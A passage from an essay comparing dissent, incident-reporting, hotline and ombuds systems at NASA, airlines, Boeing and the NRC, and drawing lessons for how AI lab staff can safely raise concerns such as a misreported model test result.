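2. If the project decides anyway and the engineer can't support the decision, the engineer tells the technical authority and asks for a formal dissent.
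3. Both sides agree on a description of what they disagree about, and each sets out the risks as it sees them.
4. A manager decides. If the engineer still objects, the authority takes the case up another level, if necessary to the administrator.

The authority has to treat the dissenter fairly and make sure people collect the necessary data in time. Rocha might have got his pictures under that second duty. But a dissenter must also bring "a well-supported argument", and NASA's managers thought Boisjoly lacked one.

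NASA sets a high bar for using the procedure. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older training document, says that "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" doesn't count as a dissent. It also mentions many dissents that led to safety improvements, but doesn't give a number. Hyde and colleagues each presented an example of their own, including one about an X-ray telescope's thrusters and another about a laser. They complain that arguments drag on after a decision, most often because nobody has filed a dissent to force an answer. So engineers do use the procedure, but some who feel strongly enough to keep arguing don't file a dissent.

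NASA has kept the system through several reviews. Its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision to retain the independent funding and improve the handling of dissent. No shuttle was lost in the 22 flights after the reforms, but the shuttle had also flown 87 times between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, so the later record is weak evidence that the reforms made flights safer.

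### Starliner, as seen by the panel and by the staff

A better test came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA and Boeing then argued for more than two months about whether the astronauts should return in the capsule.

Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said during the debate over Starliner's return that he was "hyper-focused" on combating organisational silence. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials answered rumours of formal dissents by saying there was no decision yet to dissent from. On 24 August, NASA's leaders unanimously decided to bring the capsule back empty. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, denied that the meetings had been heated.

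The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025), which advises NASA and Congress, praised NASA after its members closely observed flight readiness reviews. The panel wrote that technical authority experts had an appropriate voice and that NASA had "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe". NASA seemed to have learned the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

A year later NASA published an investigation based partly on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) recounts that some felt they had been expected to show the capsule was unsafe. Others thought Boeing and programme managers were lobbying for the capsule when they presented data, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Several complained of frustrating or unprofessional communication, and one recalled yelling in meetings.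 SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that teams outside the programme felt excluded from critical decisions.

These are recollections, and Jared Isaacman, the administrator who released them, was criticising decisions made under his predecessor. The decision was probably right. One of the capsule's own thrusters failed on the way down, leaving a single working backup whose failure would have killed a crew. NASA made the cautious choice even though its staff found it miserable to argue for. The technical authority may deserve some of the credit, but NASA also had another company's capsule available, which made caution much easier than it had been in 1986.

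NASA's formal procedure starts with a decision, but the pressure came earlier, while people were choosing which data to show. The panel's members had watched the meetings, but they heard the staff's account in interviews. An assessor inside an AI lab who can attend meetings but can't talk privately to engineers might easily report what happened in the meetings and miss the staff's account. That is a good reason to worry about OpenAI's rule that Apollo Research must involve the company before talking to staff the company hasn't pre-approved.

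The panel became more critical in its next annual report, which blamed NASA for not declaring a mishap during the flight and so leaving people confused about who had authority to decide what (SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*).

NASA handled its next dispute more openly. The heat shield on its Orion capsule charred unexpectedly during an uncrewed flight in 2022. The agency planned to send four astronauts around the Moon with a shield of the same material but a different re-entry path. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, told AccuWeather that he had spent months trying to get leaders to listen. In January 2026 Isaacman met with NASA engineers, outside critics and two reporters for more than three hours, then approved the flight, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*.

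The critics didn't get their way, but someone had to answer them in front of witnesses. A safe flight couldn't have settled the argument. One critic, Pope, told Scientific American beforehand that the mission would probably succeed but that the risk still worried him.

### Reporting mistakes to a third party

Airlines learned about dangerous near misses partly through a 1974 crash that another airline's pilots could have predicted. That December, a TWA jet flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

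The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licence. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an incident, often their own mistake, and puts their name on a detachable strip.
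2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the person with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip with a date stamp. It removes names and other identifying details, then puts the report in a public database.
4. If the report describes a current hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

If the FAA discovers the violation independently, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they can use the stamped strip to prove they filed within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

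This arrangement combines follow-up with anonymity, which company hotlines usually keep apart. NASA knows the reporter's name long enough to ask questions, which full anonymity would prevent, and then destroys the link between the name and the report. The arrangement also gives people a selfish reason to report. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter.

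As with the two hospital wards, the number of reports can't show how often anything happens, and NASA warns users of the database about this. Nobody investigates most of the reports.

Reporting a hazard also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data and found that, from 2011 to 2024, pilots of at least one airliner a month there had received a cockpit alert to avoid a helicopter. The helicopter route stayed open even though people had been submitting warnings for years.

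An AI version could suit people like Ruth's manager, who may have passed on a false sentence in good faith and would rather not admit it to the boss. The outside body would still need access to the lab's records to check what people told it.

### Training crews to challenge the captain

In March 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance, while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain emphatically said yes, and nobody asked again. The planes collided, killing 583 people. The following year a United crew circled Portland with a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's mind.

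Airlines began teaching what they now call crew resource management, and doctors borrowed the two-challenge rule from it. Junior pilots learn to state a worry plainly and repeat it, and captains learn to ask for objections and explain their plans. Crews practise together in simulators, and instructors review each crew's communication as well as its flying.

The case for the training rests partly on accident records. In 1994 the NTSB studied 37 major airline accidents in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. First officers apparently find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct them. There may be other reasons why captains were flying in so many of the accidents, such as keeping the difficult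 landings for themselves.

The evidence that the training works is good but incomplete. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but they couldn't establish that it prevented accidents. Airline crashes have become far rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also got ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance systems, and better engines and simulators in that time, so the decline can't be credited to the training alone. Measuring its effect on accidents with a controlled trial would mean leaving some crews untrained, which no airline could now ethically do.

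Cockpits also have advantages that an AI lab lacks. Both pilots can see the same instruments, so the junior pilot can quickly check what the captain says. Captains also have a personal reason to take warnings seriously, because a crash could kill them too.

### Boeing's engineers and the reporting channel nobody trusted

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some engineers employed by Boeing approve designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these engineers. In the survey, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

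Congress responded in 2020 with a law that made it punishable to interfere with such engineers and ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers read about 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed more than 250 people. They reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight.

The expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had an official channel called Speak Up, but employees weren't sure which of several reporting systems to use, or whether their reports would stay confidential or lead to action. Many preferred to tell their manager, which is sensible when the manager is good, but the panel found that managers could end up investigating concerns raised in their own chain of command. Boeing had reorganised the engineers who act for the FAA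 to protect them from pressure. The panel thought this was an improvement, though managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

Boeing said that spring that use of Speak Up had risen by more than 500% from the year before. The increase can't show whether staff trusted the channel more or had become more frightened about the aircraft. Repeating the expert panel's interviews would have been more informative.

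The pressure also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One alleged violation was that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these engineers to sign off a 737 MAX that the engineer had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The engineer had legal protection and a formal duty to refuse, but these evidently did not deter the employee.

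Boeing's case is better evidence of where pressure on engineers comes from than of what removes it, because several things changed at once, including the law, the chief executive and how closely the FAA watched the factory. It does at least show that a job title alone didn't protect the engineers. If an AI lab gives a member of staff the power to block a release, someone outside the delivery team also has to decide that person's pay.

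### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

David Robinson, the safety-report author who quit OpenAI, has called for AI labs to work more like nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses those plants, has one of the oldest written procedures for employees who disagree with its safety decisions. An employee can first refuse to sign off on a document and attach the reasons. The employee can file a differing professional opinion to contest an established position.

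1. The employee describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and sends this to a programme manager outside the employee's own line. They should normally have tried an informal discussion first.
2. A senior official appoints a small panel of people who had no part in the decision. The employee can suggest names for one of the seats.
3. The panel interviews the employee, studies the technical evidence and writes a report.
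4. The senior official decides and tells the employee why.
5. The employee can appeal, normally to the agency's top career official.
6. The agency publishes a summary. If the employee agrees, it can release the whole file.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) panel review does more for a dissenter than any policy the AI labs have published. An NRC panel judges whether the decision was right, while OpenAI's review covers whether the right people made it with sufficient information. The panel must also give its reasons in writing, and the dissenting employee has a say in who sits on it.

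Staff seldom use it, though. The agency has almost 3,000 employees and usually gets a handful of cases a year. Most of its technical arguments presumably end earlier, but staff may also regard filing as a last resort.

Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied nearby faults. He believed the plant's licence required this. The panel that reviewed his dissent disagreed, and so did the official who heard his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he filed. The plant kept running throughout. The agency had to set out its reasoning, which outsiders can now read and dispute. A procedure this slow can correct a company's policy, but it can't stop a launch that is days away.

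The NRC has also asked its own staff about reprisals. In a 2018 study, some who had formally disagreed with the agency said they later received worse appraisals or were excluded from work, and the study described how such stories discourage colleagues. The study can't give a reliable rate of retaliation because few people had filed and their accounts were self-reported. Still, they were describing what happened after they used a procedure that a safety regulator recommends to its own staff. In 2016, seven NRC engineers bypassed that procedure and raised a concern about a flaw in plants' electrical systems through a petition process meant for the public.

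### Millstone

The NRC imposed its strongest remedy for retaliation not on itself but on Northeast Utilities, which owned Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. In 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for harassing an engineer, Paul Blanch, who had raised safety concerns. Another engineer, George Galatis, had meanwhile noticed that one reactor's crew was routinely moving all of its hot fuel into a storage pool at once, which the reactor's licence didn't allow for. He pressed managers about it for well over a year, then petitioned the NRC in 1995. *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three reactors were shut down.

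In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for dealing with employees' concerns and to pay for an independent overseer, subject to the NRC's approval. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed and surveyed workers, tracked how the company handled individual complaints and reported its findings in public meetings. The reactors couldn't restart until the NRC was satisfied.

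In 1997, even under close scrutiny, managers dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns about valves. The overseer criticised the dismissals, and the company eventually accepted that it had handled them badly. It then set up a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary action before managers carried it out, and to check whether the person had recently raised a concern. An AI lab could set up a similar board at little expense. Without a review beforehand, the two sides can only argue about motive after a dismissal, as with OpenAI's three researchers.

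One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, the year the NRC lifted its order. The third never reopened. By 1999, the overseer had reported that workers had become much more willing to raise problems. It's hard to know how much the overseer contributed to this, because the company had also brought in new managers and was losing a lot of money every month the plant stayed shut. Workers also knew that a bad survey could delay the restart their jobs depended on.

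That pressure probably made Millstone's managers listen, and the assessors now working in AI labs can't apply it. Little Harbor could tell a regulator that staff were still afraid, and the regulator could keep the reactors shut down. If METR or Apollo Research found the same fear at a lab, it could publish the finding if its contract allowed, but the lab could keep training its next model.

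## Corporate hotlines and ombuds offices

Millstone's workers could complain to an overseer whose findings helped decide when their plant reopened. Most large companies instead offer their staff a hotline, such as OpenAI's Integrity Line, and some also have an ombuds office. Listed American companies have had to offer a channel for accounting complaints since 2002, but for years few outsiders knew how well these channels worked.

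### A test of real hotlines

Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, found out by using them. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, picked 250 large and medium-sized listed companies at random and wrote to their hotlines as a worried insider. An earlier version, Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), includes his four messages:

- A city councillor wants to borrow the company's car park for an event at his child's school, and the company may later need his vote on zoning.
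- A supervisor wants to hold back invoices so that this quarter's budget balances.
- A photo shows a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika on his sign.
- An employee who doesn't drink for religious reasons is losing client work to colleagues who do.

Each message ended with a question, so the company had something to answer.

Soltes first checked whether he could get through. At 49 companies (20%), at least one reporting route had an obstacle. Most were on websites, such as broken pages or links that led only to the hotline provider's general homepage. Two phone lines were dead. One company accepted "anonymous" emails only from its own staff accounts. At another, the woman who answered said he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report.

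One researcher sent 638 messages by web form or email to the companies he could reach. The companies did better than sceptics had predicted, closing or ignoring only 64 messages (10%) within two weeks. The average reply took 4.7 days, which is too slow if a model ships in three days.

The answers were less consistent. Most companies asked for more details, but 46 directly answered the question about the car park, splitting almost evenly between yes and no. One called it an improper payment, while another saw a chance to be "a good steward to the community". Two companies sent the invoice question to human resources.

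This was a fairly easy test because the companies were large and none of the messages accused a senior executive of anything. A hotline that handles a message about a car park politely might do much worse with a report that the chief executive misdescribed a test result. Soltes also points out that a company can have a working hotline and still investigate reports badly. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that before 2014 nobody there had adequately investigated the more than 100 fraud allegations that came in each year.

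Soltes cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that 83% of people who took allegations to the SEC had already raised them internally. Their companies had evidently not satisfied them. But employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to contact the SEC, so the figure doesn't measure how often internal reporting fails.

### Whether a busy hotline is a bad sign

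More reports may mean more wrongdoing or more willingness to report it, as on the hospital wards. Stubben and Welch tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) by looking at what happened to companies afterwards.

NAVEX, the largest hotline provider, gave them data on nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed American companies, but not the text of the reports. They compared each company's volume of reports with its later government fines and serious lawsuits, allowing for other differences between companies. If heavy hotline use mainly reflected wrongdoing, the companies with the most reports should later have faced the most fines and lawsuits.

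Companies with more internal reports later had fewer fines and lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is a fairly ordinary difference. Over the next three years, the heavier user had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no sign that heavier users had more staff going to regulators.

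Stubben and Welch think the reports gave managers time to fix problems. That is plausible, but the study was observational. Companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, so good management may have led to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Hotlines could also reduce lawsuits by warning a company's lawyers early enough to settle with people before they sued. A false statement to staff about a model's test results might never lead to a lawsuit, however many people reported it.

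The study is still good evidence against treating a hotline that gets no reports as a success. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reports that compliance officers told the researchers many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports. It points out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling anyone the hotline exists.

How a company responds to reports probably matters more than whether it has a hotline. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which it presents as the usual practice. The paper warns that a hotline can make such a company look compliant even when misconduct is common.

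### What happens to anonymous reports

The largest set of current figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and has an interest in making them look useful. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), a competitor, gives 56% for its own clients.

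Investigators found 34% of anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named reports. Only 31% of anonymous reporters came back to the system to read a question or add something. That was the best figure in five years, but about two in three still never saw any follow-up questions.

The 34% figure also overstates the share of anonymous reports that are confirmed, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company gets 100 anonymous reports and closes 30 of them for that reason. If it upholds 34% of the other 70, it has confirmed about 24 of the original 100. NAVEX doesn't give the number of cases closed this way, but the share seems likely to be higher for anonymous reports than for named ones.

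Anonymity can't be the whole explanation for the gap, as a comparison of channels shows.

| How the report arrived | Anonymous | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | 71% | 39% |
| Phone hotline | 50% | 33% |
| Other routes, mostly in person | 3% | 60% |

Web reports were more often anonymous than phone reports, yet investigators upheld more of them. People may use the two channels for different problems, or they may write clearer accounts than call-centre workers do. Soltes gave up on testing phone reports because the quality of the operators' notes varied so much.

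Anonymous reports are difficult to investigate, and some companies discourage them for that reason. Soltes found that 13% did so, typically by urging people to give their names. Companies with more recent violations were more likely to do this, so some of the staff with the most to report were discouraged from the safer option of reporting anonymously.

### A report that only five people could have written

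A typical person who reports through NAVEX may be one of hundreds who saw a manager bully someone, but in a small technical team, the content of a report can reveal who wrote it even if the software works perfectly.

Suppose a director tells 400 employees that a new model stayed below the company's threshold on a cyberattack test. Ruth is one of five employees who know that the model exceeded the threshold when the test was rerun with a better harness. She reports this anonymously, but when Compliance asks the director about the rerun, the director can guess that one of those five reported it.

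1. Only five people knew, so with no other clues each has a 20% chance of being the author.
2. Ruth asked awkward questions on Monday. The director thinks this makes her six times as likely to have written the report as any one of the others. Her share rises to 6 in 10, or 60%.
3. One of the other four was on a plane when the report arrived. Ruth's share is now 6 in 9, or 67%.
4. Compliance asks the anonymous author which settings the rerun used, and checks the answer with the director. Only Ruth and one colleague knew them. Her share is 6 in 7, or 86%.

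The director doesn't need to be certain that Ruth wrote the report to start giving her worse projects. At 86%, there is still about a one-in-seven chance that the colleague wrote it, in which case Ruth would be punished for something she didn't do.

The form can make this worse. Companies asked Soltes how he had learned of the problem, who else knew and whether he had already told management. If Ruth has already told her manager and says so on the form, and her manager remembers the conversation, her answer effectively identifies her.

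### Making a report harder to trace

The easiest way for Ruth to protect herself could be to change what she writes. She could ask, "Please compare the score the director announced with every run of that test in the logs." This request contains nothing that only five people knew, so any of the 400 listeners could have written it. The director may still suspect the five, since people rarely ask for such a check without a reason, but would have much less evidence. This only works if Compliance can read the logs without the director's help.

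OpenAI and Anthropic both offer two-way messaging, which makes vague reports more useful. But as step 4 shows, each answer may also make the reporter easier to identify. Ruth should be able to decline a question, and investigators should avoid passing her exact words to anyone she has accused.

A company can also pool reports. An outside body holds each report sealed until a second person makes a matching one, then releases both. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built a system like this for survivors of sexual assault. Pooling doesn't hide people well in a team of five. If the director knows that two of the five reported, the average chance that a given member is a reporter is 40%, up from 20% with a single reporter. But two witnesses are harder to dismiss as cranks, and punishing both looks worse than punishing one. The main drawback is that a second report may never come, or may come only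 after the company has released the model.

Asking everyone might work better. If an outsider privately asked all five engineers every week whether any run had crossed a threshold, Ruth could answer truthfully without having to come forward. The director would know that somebody had talked, but wouldn't know that anyone had volunteered the information.

Outside intake means another company takes the report. More than 90% of the phone hotlines in Soltes's sample already used an outside provider. The provider can keep phone numbers and internet addresses from the employer, but it sends the report to the employer, which investigates. To keep the director from guessing that Ruth made the report, the provider would also have to check the logs and tell the company only what it found in them.

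### A visit to an ombuds office

An ombudsperson gives staff a conversation before they have to decide whether to report anything. The profession has four standards, which the International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) sets beside their older versions. In practice they come to this:

- **Independence.** The ombudsperson holds no other post in the organisation that might compromise the role, and decides alone whether and how to act on a concern.
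- **Neutrality**, or impartiality. The ombudsperson takes neither the employee's side nor the company's.
- **Confidentiality.** Nobody else learns what a visitor said unless the visitor agrees. The code that APSA, the American Political Science Association, uses makes one exception, for an apparent "imminent risk of serious harm".
- **Informality.** The ombudsperson takes no part in formal investigations or hearings.

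An ombuds office's independence has limits, because senior management approves its charter, according to the International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice & Code of Ethics*.

Suppose Ruth's company has an ombuds office. She describes the director's announcement, and the ombudsperson asks whether she wants a correction, a delay, or just to know if she has misunderstood. They go through her options, including Compliance, a lawyer of her own and doing nothing. If the office can make informal inquiries, as the University of California's ombuds offices can, the ombudsperson could, with Ruth's permission, ask the head of the review body which runs the group had seen. A vague question would protect her better than a precise one about the rerun, which would point to the same five people.

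The head of the review body may well answer, because the person asking is neutral and can speak to the chief executive. But the head can refuse, and the ombudsperson can't demand the logs. This weakness is partly deliberate. If the office could seize records and rule on who was right, the director would need a defence and Ruth's conversation would become evidence, so both would speak less freely. If people from four teams describe false claims about approvals, the ombudsperson can still tell leaders about the pattern without naming any of them.

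An ombuds office's exception to confidentiality for serious harm may cover concerns that staff at an AI lab want to raise privately. If an employee says that a dangerous model ships on Thursday, the ombudsperson might decide that the risk is serious and imminent, and tell someone without the employee's permission. The employee should ask how the office interprets the exception before giving details.

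### Whether the conversation stays confidential

An ombudsperson can promise confidentiality, but a court may order them to testify. The profession's association, formerly called the International Ombudsman Association, bases its promise of confidentiality partly on "a claim of privilege". American courts have disagreed about whether to recognize that privilege.

Federal courts have disagreed about whether conversations with a company's ombudsman are privileged. In *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas* (1991), a trial court in Missouri protected conversations with the aircraft maker's ombudsman. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), an appeals court refused to recognise a privilege, noting that the company had offered no evidence that ombuds offices settle disputes better than other methods. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

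Offices therefore try to have little to hand over. UC Santa Cruz Ombuds promises in its *Standards of Practice* to keep no permanent records about visitors. This protects Ruth if someone searches the files, but it leaves her without proof that she raised the problem.

Ruth could lose legal protection if she reports only to an ombudsperson. California's SB 53 protects internal reports only if they go to people with certain kinds of authority, and an ombudsperson who follows the four standards has none of them. A careful ombudsperson would tell Ruth this at the start and suggest that she also send a short written report to someone with the required authority.

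### Helping staff or containing complaints

Ombuds offices are most useful to people who aren't yet sure that anything is wrong. These people can test a suspicion without accusing anyone, and find out where to take it. Many doubts about a leader's statement are this tentative, and a neutral person will resolve some of them by asking one question.

Critics argue that such offices keep complaints from spreading. A 1993 study by Lauren Edelman and colleagues found that people who handled discrimination complaints inside American organisations tended to treat alleged rights violations as management problems or personality clashes. An ombudsperson could easily do the same with Ruth's complaint, treating the director's false score as a "communication issue". She and the director might have a civil meeting, but 400 people would still believe that the model passed as the release date and any legal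 deadlines got closer.

Ombuds offices don't have to work like this, and a good ombuds would ask who else had heard the false score. But confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell a good office from a bad one. If an office keeps no records of its visitors, researchers can't trace what happened to the concerns those visitors raised.

The appeals court's 1997 complaint would still be fair today, because there is little evidence on outcomes. Offices count their cases and survey their visitors, but those visitors chose to come and may like the ombudsperson regardless of what happened afterwards. The International Ombuds Association's *Resources for Practicing Ombuds* describes an "Ombuds Effectiveness Project" that gathers offices' reports, brochures and surveys into a toolkit for members. The toolkit may help them present their work, but it doesn't compare similar companies with and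 without an office, and nobody appears to have run a trial that does.

### How often people suffer for reporting

The most quoted figures on retaliation come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an association that surveys employees around the world. According to Jaeger, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation in both the 2020 and 2023 ECI reports. VCU's *Compliance Corner* describes one ECI survey of more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries.

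A large sample doesn't fix the selection problem, because the 46% covers only people who reported something. Employees who expected reprisals and kept quiet are missing, and they might have fared worse. On the other hand, someone who reported a problem, got thanks and forgot about it may not count that as reporting misconduct. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as retaliation. Some will blame a report for a bad appraisal they would have got anyway, while others will never learn why they missed a promotion.

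In an earlier ECI survey, the rate of reported retaliation ranged from 29% in China to 74% in India, according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*. Employers in India may retaliate more often, but people in the two countries may also differ in what they call retaliation or what they feel safe telling a pollster.

EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 16% of employees had faced retaliation for reporting or seen someone else suffer for it, compared with four in ten board members. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reports that 54% of people in EY's survey who had used a whistleblowing hotline said they had faced pressure not to.

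Companies' own investigators uphold only 16% of retaliation complaints, according to NAVEX, compared with 44% of reports in general. Many of the complaints may be mistaken, but an investigator employed by the company also has to prove a manager's motive, which is difficult even for a court. Neither the surveys nor the case files therefore show the true rate of retaliation.

A lab could get a better estimate by letting an outsider compare the pay, appraisals and departures of people who had raised safety concerns with those of similar colleagues who hadn't. The outsider would need their names, so the comparison would miss everyone who reported anonymously. With only a few dozen people to study at each lab, learning much would probably take several labs and several years.
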